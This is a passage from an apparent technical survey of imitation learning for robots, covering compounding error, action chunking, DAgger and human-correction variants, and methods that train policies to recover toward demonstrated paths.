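The result is harsher if the system may be unstable by itself, as in the first example. For any method that learns only from recordings, some problem in the family then leads to an excess cost of at least order $2^T\varepsilon_n$, again up to a ceiling. This holds even if the method's policies are jagged, random or equipped with memory. The proof needs at least 43 state variables for a task of 100 steps.

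When the offset is a single variable, a policy can correct it without fully knowing the dynamics. Suppose the offset follows $x' = \pm\rho x + u$, where the learner knows $\rho$ but not the sign. A policy can command $-\rho x$ on odd steps and $+\rho x$ on even steps. One of the first two commands cancels the offset exactly, and the system then stays at rest. A policy with memory can instead compare the offset before and after its first command, work out the sign, and use the right correction from then on. This policy uses what it observes during the run to correct errors that no recording covers.

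Better data can remove the problem even when the physics is unstable. Suppose the expert's states at each step after the first are spread smoothly over a region instead of concentrated on a thin path, with little of the data near the region's edge. If the expert's control is stable, both policies are smooth, and the training error is small enough, then the execution error of plain cloning grows only in proportion to $T$. In the one-line system, recordings that start up to 5 mm from the path would be enough. At 5 mm, the clone that commands $-0.05x$ misses the expert's command by 2.75 mm, and training would correct a gap of that size. The clone wouldn't have to get close to the expert's $-0.6x$, because any coefficient between $-0.1$ and $-2.1$ makes the offset shrink. Recordings of an expert who never strays can be the worst data to clone from. One remedy is to add noise to the expert's commands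 while recording.

The researchers also simulated their hard stable system, measuring how far each policy let a coordinate stray from zero, where the expert keeps it. A standard network trained with squared loss drifted badly, and its error in control rose during training even as its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy, which samples its actions from a learned distribution, drifted less. Executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further, with no sign of exponential growth. Sending random commands or none caused more drift at first, but the error did not accumulate, and both ended up with less drift than every learned policy. They did well because the system settles by itself and the test measured drift in only one direction. Neither could carry out a task such as putting a cup on a shelf, and the researchers had designed the system to make simple policies fail.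 Still, it is odd that executing actions without checking their results was among the best ways to control drift.

### Why executing a chunk blindly can reduce drift

Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunks. Arguments about why chunks help mostly concern how many actions a policy executes from each chunk, not how many it predicts.

The stable system $x' = 0.9x + u$ shows how action chunks can reduce compounding errors. The expert's offset halves at every step, so its commands halve too. Suppose the clone has learned to halve its commands but gets the first one wrong, $+0.15x$ instead of $-0.4x$. If it takes a new observation at every step, its offset grows by 5% a step, as before. If it instead predicts ten commands from one observation and executes them all, the wrong commands become negligible within a few steps and the system's own stability shrinks the offset to 0.48 times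 its starting value by the tenth step. Over 100 steps, an offset of 1 mm becomes about 0.0006 mm instead of 130 mm. Chunking helps here because the clone observes less often, so it has fewer chances to feed its error back into the system.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this, assuming that the system is stable by itself and that the chunk of commands would stabilize some imagined version of the system, even an inaccurate one. If the executed chunk is long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is then at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants, and chunks longer than that add little. Predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action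 doesn't give the guarantee.

They tested this on Tool Hang, a difficult task in Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot arms. To exclude other explanations, they first trained a deterministic policy that acts on the full state of the simulation, then used its runs as demonstrations, so there was no human hesitation to copy and no hidden information. Among clones trained on 100 of these runs, executing somewhat longer chunks raised success sharply, while the predicted chunk length had only a small, temporary effect. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running body without a low-level controller to steady it, chunking severely hurt performance. This fits the theorem, as does a calculation on the unstable one-line system. Ten-step chunks from the clone that commands $-0.05x$, with each later command half the one before, would turn a 1 mm deviation into almost 6 m over 100 steps.

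For the cup arm, the motor controller provides the relevant stability, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why chunking suits robot arms. They note that chunks also stop a clone from stalling where the demonstrators paused.

### Demonstrators who remember

A rival account of why action chunks help focuses on pauses. A person opening a drawer may stop for several steps to check their grip before pulling. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, but the person knows how long they have waited. A policy that sees only the last frame or two lacks this information, so it can wait indefinitely or move too soon. If it executes a chunk that contains both the pause and the pull, it only has to get the timing right once. Researchers call a demonstrator *non-Markovian* when their actions depend on the past as well as the current state.

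Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this is the main reason for long chunks. They trained diffusion policies on camera images, with two frames of context and 15 predicted actions, and varied the number executed from 1 to 15. One simulated task was to pick up a table leg, insert it into a table top and screw it in. They wrote one program that demonstrated the task using only the current and previous states, and another with hidden habits that resemble a person's, such as waiting up to 16 steps before the next stage or repeating an alignment movement a secret number of times.

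Clones of human demonstrators succeeded most often at an intermediate execution length. Clones of the memoryless program did best when they executed one action at a time, and got worse as the execution length grew. Adding the hidden habits to the program made an intermediate length best again. The same difference between human and memoryless demonstrators appeared in three other tasks, which were pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. In a typical failure at short execution lengths, the gripper hovered over the table leg, lining up repeatedly without closing. Faithful copying explains this more simply than a forgotten goal does, because each alignment movement copies the demonstrations and two frames do not show how many the robot has already made.

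They then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the memoryless program did best when it executed four actions at a time, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the advantage of longer execution mostly disappeared for that clone, but not for clones of the program with hidden habits. Three rounds of 40 expert corrections made little difference to the best execution length.

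If missing memory is the problem, a policy with more memory should not need long chunks. On 200 human demonstrations of the table task, the best execution length was 6 for policies that saw 2 frames, and 1 or 2 for policies that saw 16 or 20. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The improvement in success is modest, and the shift toward frequent observation is the more striking result. The same shift appeared on two tasks with real two-armed robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag:

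| Frames the policy sees | Actions executed per observation | Single pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 75% and 90% could easily be luck. The pattern across the four rows is less likely to be luck because it repeats in both tasks and in the simulations. With two actions per observation, twelve frames did worse than eight on both tasks, probably because a policy needs more data to learn from a longer history.

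Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the Tool Hang result. The training set may have been small enough to increase compounding error, or the expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, may have become effectively non-Markovian once its failed runs were removed. The explanation based on removing failed runs is hard to reconcile with a deterministic expert, which gives the same command in a given state whether or not the run later succeeds. A small training set fits their own finding at 100 demonstrations, the same number Zhang and colleagues used.

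### Old observations and hidden ensembles

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, separate the possible causes of chunking's benefit by using a *delayed policy* as a control. This policy computes a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and doesn't commit to a sequence of actions. If it performs as well as chunking, the benefit can't come from making fewer decisions or from executing smooth sequences.

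On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, it did better than match it. On Robomimic it fell short. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best chunk length and the best delay for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | New action each step, latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
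| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Old observations help for two reasons. First, human actions in Libero-90 were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people respond late and pause. Second, an old observation is closer to the start of the run, when the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data. For smooth, deterministic physics, Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunks and delays of $k$ steps equally lower the worst-case growth of error, from order $2^T$ to at most order $(k+1)^{T/k}$. They add that when the commands are absolute target positions, as for the cup arm, this growth is only of order $T^2$ without chunks and $T^2/k$ with them.

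Their third cause explains the last column. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the one before, and so on back through the chunk. It works like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. The random-delay policy draws a new delay at each step, so it uses all of these predictors without executing a chunk. It came close to chunking or beat it on every benchmark. It also matched or beat chunking on a real arm, while a fixed delay generally did not. The real-arm test used three pick-and-place tasks, with 50 demonstrations each and 50 trials per policy.

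Across the Libero-90 tasks, chunking helped about as much where the demonstrators were easy to predict from the current observation as where they were not, which complicates the case for memory as the main cause. The two research groups probably differ because of the amount of data. Fifty demonstrations per task is well below the point at which compounding error stopped mattering much for Zeng and colleagues. It may also be too few to learn from a long history, which Lazzati and colleagues say usually works badly. Both groups agree that the demonstrators' memory is one cause, and neither finds that blind execution is generally necessary. Fast control is an exception. Lazzati and colleagues worked at 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could not replace chunks unless each decision covered five commands, perhaps because people do not revise their movements that often.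 The cup arm, at 50 commands a second, is in that range.

### What a chunk does to a push

Chunking makes policies less responsive. Zeng and colleagues note that leading policies execute actions for half a second to a second without a new observation. During that time, a policy cannot respond to a push, whatever its goal.

Suppose a clone has learned the expert's rule for the first one-line system exactly, $u = -0.6x$, and executes ten commands per observation. Undisturbed, it follows the expert's path perfectly. If someone pushes the gripper 1 mm to the side just after an observation, the remaining commands don't correct for the push because they were chosen before it. By the next observation the offset has grown to 2.6 mm, whereas the expert would have reduced it to 0.001 mm. The clone then brings the offset down to about 0.003 mm over the next ten steps, so an observer who stopped watching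 before those steps would wrongly conclude that it does not correct errors.

The stable system, $x' = 0.9x + u$, misleads in the opposite direction, because its stability can be mistaken for steering by the policy. The same push shrinks to 0.35 mm before the policy observes it, much as a motor controller pulls a real arm back without the policy's help. This is the kind of stability that makes chunking safe in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

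Delays have a similar effect, even though a delayed policy chooses a new action at every step. With a ten-step delay at 20 commands a second, a push doesn't affect the policy's commands for half a second. Since chunks and delays often raise success on undisturbed runs, the policy with the best benchmark score may be among the slowest to respond to a disturbance. If an arm that has just lost its cup keeps moving toward the shelf, it may only be finishing a chunk. Only the commands it issues after the next observation can show whether it will go back for the cup.

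## Correcting the learner in the states it reaches: DAgger and human takeovers

Demonstrations of a task done well contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, and none of recovering from the particular mistakes a clone makes. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, supplies these examples by running the clone and having the expert label the states it reaches with the right actions. The expert must be able to name the right action in any state, including states the expert would never have entered.

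For the cup arm, the procedure is:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learning algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings. So far this is plain behavior cloning.
2. The current policy controls the arm for some runs.
3. For every state in those runs, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The arm does not execute these actions, which serve only as labels.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the algorithm trains a new policy on the whole collection.
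5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the experimenter keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

In the unstable one-line system, the clone learned too weak a correction from nearly motionless recordings, and expert labels in the states it reaches can correct this. Once the clone has drifted to 173 mm, the expert's label is $-104$ mm and the clone's own command is about $-9$ mm, which produces a large training error. Labels also distinguish systems A and B, which gave identical recordings but needed opposite corrections. A single label at a nonzero $x$ shows whether the expert answers with $-1.4x$ or $+0.9x$.

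### The mixing weight

Step 2 has an optional variation. At each step of round $i$, a weighted coin decides who controls the arm, the expert with probability $\beta_i$ or the policy $\hat\pi_i$ otherwise:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

The expert labels every visited state, whether the expert or the learner chose the action. Setting $\beta_1 = 1$ makes the first round an ordinary set of demonstrations. In later rounds $\beta$ falls, for example by half each time. Letting the expert choose some of the actions is useful early on, because a poor policy spends much of its time in states that a better one will never visit.

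The drawback is that the arm then visits the states reached by a mixture of the expert and the policy, not those the policy would reach alone. Ross and colleagues prove that the two distributions differ by at most $2T\beta_i$, where the largest possible difference is 2. In a 500-step task, this bound is uninformative until $\beta_i$ drops below 1/500, which happens in round ten if $\beta$ starts at 1 and halves every round. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ shrink toward zero as rounds accumulate. The simplest schedule puts the expert in control for the first round only, and Ross and colleagues report that it often works best.

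### Why DAgger is no-regret learning

In *online learning*, a learner commits to a policy, finds out its loss, commits to another, and so on, and the loss may change from round to round in any way at all. *Regret* is the gap between the learner's average loss and that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if that gap is at most some $\gamma_N$ that goes to zero:

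$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \;\le\; \gamma_N$$

Ross and colleagues treat each round of DAgger as one round of this game. The loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ measures how badly $\pi$ fits the expert's labels in the states visited in round $i$. Retraining on all the data collected so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds, a strategy called Follow-the-Leader. It is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. After many rounds, one more batch of labels barely moves the minimum of the total loss, so the policy that was best before the batch is still nearly best after it.

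Suppose for simplicity that the expert never takes the controls. Then $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the policy's error in the states it reaches itself. This is the quantity $\varepsilon_\pi$, which behavior cloning leaves uncontrolled. The best of the $N$ policies is at least as good as their average, so

$$\min_i \varepsilon_{\hat\pi_i} \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the single policy that best fits all the labels from all the rounds. Substituting this into the earlier bound $J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon_\pi$ leaves an extra term $uT\gamma_N$. For strongly convex losses $\gamma_N$ shrinks about as fast as $1/N$, so if the number of rounds is on the order of $uT$, up to logarithmic factors, the extra term is a constant:

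$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

With $T = 500$, $u = 20$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$, the excess cost is at most 10 plus that constant, while the quadratic bound at the same error rate is 250. Using the same error rate for both favors DAgger somewhat, because DAgger's is measured on messier states than those the expert visits and will usually be higher.

The guarantee requires a recoverable task, because the growth is quadratic again if $u$ is close to $T$. It also requires a small $\varepsilon_N$, so some policy in the class has to fit the expert's labels in all the states collected. When the expert responds to something the cameras miss, no such policy exists, and more rounds don't help. When the class contains a deterministic expert, $\varepsilon_N$ is zero, but Foster and colleagues showed that log-loss cloning also does well in this case, without any labels from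 the expert during training.

The loss has to be strongly convex and at least as large as the count of disagreements. A regularized linear policy can satisfy the convexity requirement, but a neural network does not. For joint angles, the count of disagreements is as uninformative here as in the quadratic bound. A loss at least as large as the task's own cost avoids this problem, and the total cost is then at most $T\varepsilon_N + O(1)$, which does not include $u$.

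The required number of rounds is the least realistic condition. For $u = 20$ and $T = 500$, it is on the order of $uT$, or 10,000, even with unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proven requirement is on the order of $u^2T^2$, or 100 million. Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds in their experiments. The theorem gives a reason to expect the procedure to work, but little indication of how well 20 rounds of training will do in a particular case. It also covers only the best policy in the sequence, or one picked at random, and not necessarily the last.

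### The experiments of 2011

The first test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person demonstrated the steering. The policy was a linear function of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen and updated the steering five times a second. Each method ran for 20 rounds of one lap, with about 1,000 labeled states per lap.

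The plain clone did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from the clone's mistakes. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, did better, but after 20 rounds its kart still fell about twice a lap. DAgger's kart almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

SMILe also trains in the states that the current policy reaches, but it keeps every policy and, at each step, picks one at random with fixed weights. Ross and colleagues attribute some of its problems to this randomness, and the weights show why. With the setting they used, the first policy, which is the plain clone, still chooses about 11% of the actions after 20 rounds, more than any other policy.

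In Super Mario Bros., the character has to cross a stage while avoiding enemies and gaps. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The policy took as input a grid of cells around Mario and its own last few actions, and predicted which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 labeled states.

Here too the plain clone's performance stagnated as demonstrations accumulated. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and no recording showed Mario right next to one. DAgger's clone also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labeled those states with a jump, and later policies got free. On stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's best mean distance was 3,030 units, when $\beta$ halved each round, compared with 2,980 when the expert was in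 control only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's occasional help, the early rounds filled up with near-identical data of Mario standing in one place. Even DAgger's best result was only about 70% of the length of an easy stage, though some of the error was probably unavoidable because the linear policy, unlike the planner, had no information about the future.

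They also applied DAgger to reading handwritten words letter by letter, where each prediction becomes an input to the next, as in Kääriäinen's sequence. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. Training it with the correct previous letter as an added input raised this to 83.6%, and training with DAgger on the program's own previous guesses raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, but the previous letter makes up only a small part of the input.

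### What it costs to label everything

In Mario, the expert was a program, so producing 5,000 labels a round took almost no effort. A human expert has to label every state by hand. For the cup arm, that means moving a hand controller throughout every run while the arm follows the learned policy instead of the controller.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this also makes the labels worse. People steer by watching the effects of their steering, and the expert gets no such feedback when the policy has control. When a coin toss switches control back and forth, the machine seems to respond late, and people compensate by changing how they steer. Pilots are known to overcorrect in a similar way, to the point of making an aircraft oscillate. Alternating between two controllers can cause instability even if each is stable alone. In their driving experiment, DAgger's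 results became erratic in the later rounds, when $\beta$ had fallen and the policy was in control more often, and they suspect that the human's labels had deteriorated. Letting a half-trained policy drive a car is also dangerous.

Researchers have responded with variants that ask the expert for less. They differ mainly in what triggers a request.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network, the safety policy, alongside the one that drives. Without consulting the expert, the safety policy predicts from the camera image whether the driving policy's steering angle would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. When it predicts a larger gap, the expert drives, and SafeDAgger adds only those states to the training data. In a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert,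 SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger and led to fewer crashes. Zhang and Cho say that it keeps much of DAgger's guarantee if the threshold rises gradually. That is hard to see from the algorithm, since a threshold above every possible gap would leave no states to label.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until a person judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes over, steers back to safety with uninterrupted control, and hands the car back. Only the person's driving becomes training data. This only partly follows DAgger's approach of labeling the states the policy reaches. Each takeover begins in such a state, but the person's own driving produces the states that follow, and states where the person does not step in get no labels.

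Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained only by behavior cloning left the road six times and collided once. DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. They caution that there is too little data for statistical significance. HG-DAgger's steering was also closer to a human's than DAgger's was. The method depends on someone who can spot danger and react in time.

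Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the driving policy's uncertainty. The policy was an ensemble of networks, and they measured its uncertainty by the spread of the networks' predictions. They recorded this value at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the recorded values to get the threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per meter when it started in a state above the threshold as when it started in one below it. EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method, let the policy act only while such a measure was low, but it provided no way to choose the threshold.

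Each handover also interrupts whatever else the human is doing. With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth many times in a few seconds if the prediction hovers around it. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) extends SafeDAgger to reduce this switching. It reports 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average across three simulated control tasks, and both 60% fewer switches and a 60% higher success rate with a real robot handling fabric. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot asks for help when a state is novel, meaning unlike the training data, or risky, and a budget limits how much help it may request.

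*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) collects expert labels after the run instead of handing over control during it. It passes each visited state through many copies of the network, each with some units randomly removed, and sends the expert only the states on which the copies disagree most. In a car-racing game, labeling the 20% of states with the most disagreement was enough for every training run to succeed within ten rounds, while choosing the same number at random led to success in only 40% of runs. On HalfCheetah, DADAgger performed about as well as DAgger with 10% of the labels, though neither matched the expert. However, the copies can agree on a wrong action. The expert then never sees that state, and the policy keeps making the same mistake. When training started with no demonstrations, 30 of the 50 rounds failed in much the same way, which Haridas and colleagues think may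 be due to this problem.

### Human corrections in current robots

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prescribes what the human should do after taking over. The operator steps in when failure looks imminent and first moves the robot back to a familiar state, undoing progress if necessary. The operator then completes the current stage of the task, and the run ends. Training uses the operator's segments, the original demonstrations, and any runs that the robot completed alone.

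They tested this on two-armed robots with long tasks, the hardest of which was probably hanging a shirt. The robot takes a hanger off a rack, passes it to the other gripper, works it into both sides of the collar, and hangs the shirt up. With about 5 hours of data, not counting the robot's own successful runs, the policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system reached 75% on a closely matched task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. With 60 trials, the true rate could easily lie between 66% and 87%, so the two success rates are effectively tied and the main result is the saving in data. In a direct comparison on the same robot, the method used half as much data as ordinary demonstrations and did at least as well. It also consistently beat HG-DAgger.

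Their explanation is that returning to a familiar state is easier to learn than continuing the task. A shirt can lie on the table in many positions from which the robot knows how to start, but a hanger can sit correctly in a collar in only a few ways. Operators left to their own judgment mostly continue the task, although Kelly and colleagues had intended takeovers to return the robot to safety. In the simulated task, frames of returning made up between a tenth and a quarter of what operators recorded under HG-DAgger's looser rules, but a third to a half under the new one. Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, 3.68% of episodes included any.

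A policy that can go back can also try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time, but independence is a generous assumption. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary cloned policy retry after failing, up to five attempts in all, on six simulated tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47% to only 59%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to about 95%. Some failures may have left the objects out of reach, but Hao and colleagues note that a policy often repeats its mistake. Their alternative to human correction briefly retrains the policy after each failure, steering it away from the actions that seem to have caused the failure, and this raised the average to 63%. Hu and colleagues report that success rose with the number of recoveries a policy made, but they measured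 this across successive rounds of training, so the later policies had also seen more data of every kind.

Hu and colleagues leave the use of their method on large general-purpose robot models to future work. *InfraVLA* (Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to a vision-language-action model built around a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model drives a robot through a warehouse using the building's ceiling cameras and the robot's own. The supervisor was A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, rather than a person. During a practice run, A* took over around the point where the robot strayed more than half a meter from the demonstrated path. It drove the robot back to within 5 cm of the path, and this return was the only part of the run used as training data.

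In one task, forklifts blocked some aisles, and the robot had to choose an open one. The table gives results over 72 simulated scenarios.

| Training | Reached the goal | Took the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling cameras | 73.6% | 55.6% |
| With ceiling cameras, demonstrations only | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| Further training on demonstrations only | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| Further training with 6 recovery runs | 100% | 91.7% |
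| Further training with 24 recovery runs | 100% | 95.8% |

There were only six recovery runs, but they supplied half of the training samples in that stage. They seem to have taught the robot more than how to return to its path. In the demonstrations, every crossing to another aisle began with the same slight turn, so the policy made the same mistake as the braking car and learned to cross whenever it was slightly turned, whatever the ceiling cameras showed. In the recovery runs, the robot was often slightly turned for no particular reason, so the turn no longer predicted a crossing and the policy had to use the cameras. Each result comes from a single training run, and the recovery stage took place only in simulation.

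Both projects support DAgger's premise that corrections should start from the learner's own errors. Hu and colleagues argue that failures staged by an operator may not resemble the policy's own failures. Vierling and colleagues tried recovery data from staged starting points on a real four-legged robot, and the robot performed worse.

### What the labels teach

DAgger changes where the training states come from, but the objective is still to match the expert's action in each state. The learner therefore learns how the expert responds to the learner's errors. By the fifteenth lap, the kart's data covered the places where earlier versions had gone wrong, labeled with the expert's steering. When the kart pulled back from the edge, it may have been reproducing those labels, just as it reproduced the expert's steering on ordinary bends. Likewise, Mario's jump away from a wall is no more evidence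 of a goal of finishing the stage than his other jumps are.

The shirt-hanging arm is the more misleading case. Operators had shown it how to back away from a missed collar and line up again, though giving up progress for a better attempt looks like persistence toward a goal. Their screen showed a heatmap of where the grippers had been in the original demonstrations, so they knew where to back up to. The arm's recovery would look new if compared only with those demonstrations. An observer has to compare it with the corrections from every round, which cover the states the policy is most likely to end up in.

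Corrections can still teach a policy more than the recorded responses. Vierling and colleagues trained a separate policy, leaving two of the nine patterns of blocked aisles out of both the demonstrations and the recovery runs. On those two patterns, recovery training raised success from 6 of 18 scenarios to 16. The policy could not have copied a correction for a pattern that was not in its training data, so it must have learned something more general about blocked aisles. The generalization is small, because each aisle had been blocked in some other pattern during training.

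## Two kinds of trained recovery: back to the demonstrated path, or on to the outcome

DAgger needs an expert who can label a partly trained learner's mistakes. Several other methods teach recovery without one, and most of them train the agent to return to states that the demonstrations cover. A newer approach has the agent plan its own way to the outcome. The difference matters when the demonstrated path no longer leads there.

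### Disturbing the demonstrator

From the start, vehicles trained by behavior cloning lacked examples of recovery. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that ALVINN would steer toward the edge of the road and fail to get back.

DART adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands during recording. The machine drifts slightly off course, and the recording includes the person's corrections. Each state is labeled with the command the person gave, not the noisy one the machine executed. Because the recorded states spread out around the path, a clone that corrects too weakly has a training error large enough for training to reduce.

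Ideally the noise resembles the clone's own errors, but the clone does not exist until the data do. DART gets around this by working in batches. It trains a clone $\hat\pi$ on the first batch, compares the clone's commands with the demonstrator's, and shapes the noise for the next batch accordingly:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

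The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how large the clone's errors are in each direction, so a clone that errs mostly sideways leads to mostly sideways noise. The second formula rescales the noise so that its expected total squared size over $T$ steps equals $\alpha$, the designer's guess at the final clone's total squared error.

Laskey and colleagues prove that noise improves an upper bound on covariate shift whenever the clone makes errors. Without noise that bound is infinite, because a deterministic demonstrator would never give the clone's slightly different command, so any finite bound is an improvement. The experiments are better evidence that noise helps. On four simulated walking and running bodies, their noise method, DART, performed as well as DAgger. On the most complex, a humanoid, noise reduced the demonstrating program's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies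 DAgger had to run earned over 80% less than the demonstrator. Noise of equal size in every direction did poorly and led to unsafe policies.

Four people also taught a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries in a cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more with each method. A trial succeeded if the robot cleared a path to the bottle, and a preplanned motion then did the grasping. Cloning succeeded 49% of the time and DART 79%. Doubling $\alpha$ lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the people found the noise hard to handle.

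A person who corrects a nudge is trying to reach the result and may take any route to it. After a small nudge, the best route is nearly always back to the original path, so a policy trained on the recordings mostly learns to return to that path from deviations about as large as the noise. The recordings contain no examples of what to do when a cup has fallen over.

### Making the demonstrations attract the robot

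Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, leave the data alone and constrain the policy. They describe the system by the robot's state $x$ and the state of its surroundings $y$, and write $z$ for the gap between the current state and a nearby demonstrated one. For small gaps, the gap's rate of change is approximately

$$\dot z = A z$$

The matrix $A$ depends on the physics of the robot, the physics of its surroundings, and the policy. Its eigenvalues are, roughly, the rates at which different parts of the gap grow. If all of them have negative real parts, the gap closes by itself. Training minimizes

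$$\sum_{(x,y,u)} \Big[\, \lVert u - \pi_\theta(x,y)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max\big(0,\, \mathrm{Re}\,\sigma_i\big) \Big]$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$ at each recorded state and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an offset grows at a rate of 0.1 without control and the clone commands $-kx$, so that $A = 0.1 - k$. With $k = 0.05$ the clone may fit quiet recordings almost perfectly, yet it pays a penalty until $k$ reaches 0.1. The penalty then vanishes, so it ensures that the gap stops growing but not that it closes quickly. Because the designer supplies the physics, the penalty could also tell systems A and B apart.

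The designer often can't supply all of it. Mehta and colleagues built an air hockey robot with a model of how its own arm moves but not of how the puck will bounce. For such cases they stabilize only the robot's part of $A$ and shrink the part that describes how strongly the robot responds to its surroundings. Their bound on the robot's deviation grows exponentially with time unless that response is zero. But a cup arm with no response to the shelf's position won't adjust its path if the shelf has moved. The imitation term discourages this only if the recordings show the shelf in different places. Mehta and colleagues also warn that a stable policy may come to rest before finishing the task, so they keep the imitation term.

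### Steering back toward the data

A separate recovery policy can return the agent to the demonstrated path. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) describes one method, RECO, using the example of a taxi on a grid. Suppose the taxi reaches a square that isn't in any recording of its current trip. A recording of another trip may pass through that square, and the taxi moves the same way wherever the passenger is waiting. RECO therefore ignores the passenger and the destination and builds a simulator from the moves in all trips. In the simulator, the taxi earns a reward of 1 in any demonstrated state and 0 elsewhere. Later rewards count for less, so the best policy is the shortest known way back to a state that the demonstrations cover for the current passenger and destination. The clone then takes over. If the simulator contains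 no way back, the taxi asks a human for the next action.

RECO requested help far less often than agents without a recovery policy, and its solutions were only slightly worse. But its designer has to choose well which parts of the state to ignore. Ignoring the taxi's north–south position, for example, would group squares that have a wall beside them with squares that don't, and some of the pooled moves would fail.

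This recovery policy plans a route to a familiar state, and it can drive a route that nobody drove on that trip. The reward has no term for delivering the passenger, so a new route is not enough to show that an agent seeks the outcome of its task.

Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, apply a similar idea to a real arm that sees through a camera. One network converts each image into a point, trained so that a commanded movement $a$ shifts the point by exactly $a$. The points therefore track the gripper's position. A second network estimates $\rho$, the density of demonstrated gripper positions, which is high where the demonstrators often went. The recovery action moves the gripper uphill on this density:

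$$\pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla\rho\big(E(s)\big), \qquad \tilde\pi(s) = \bar\rho\,\pi(s) + (1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s)$$

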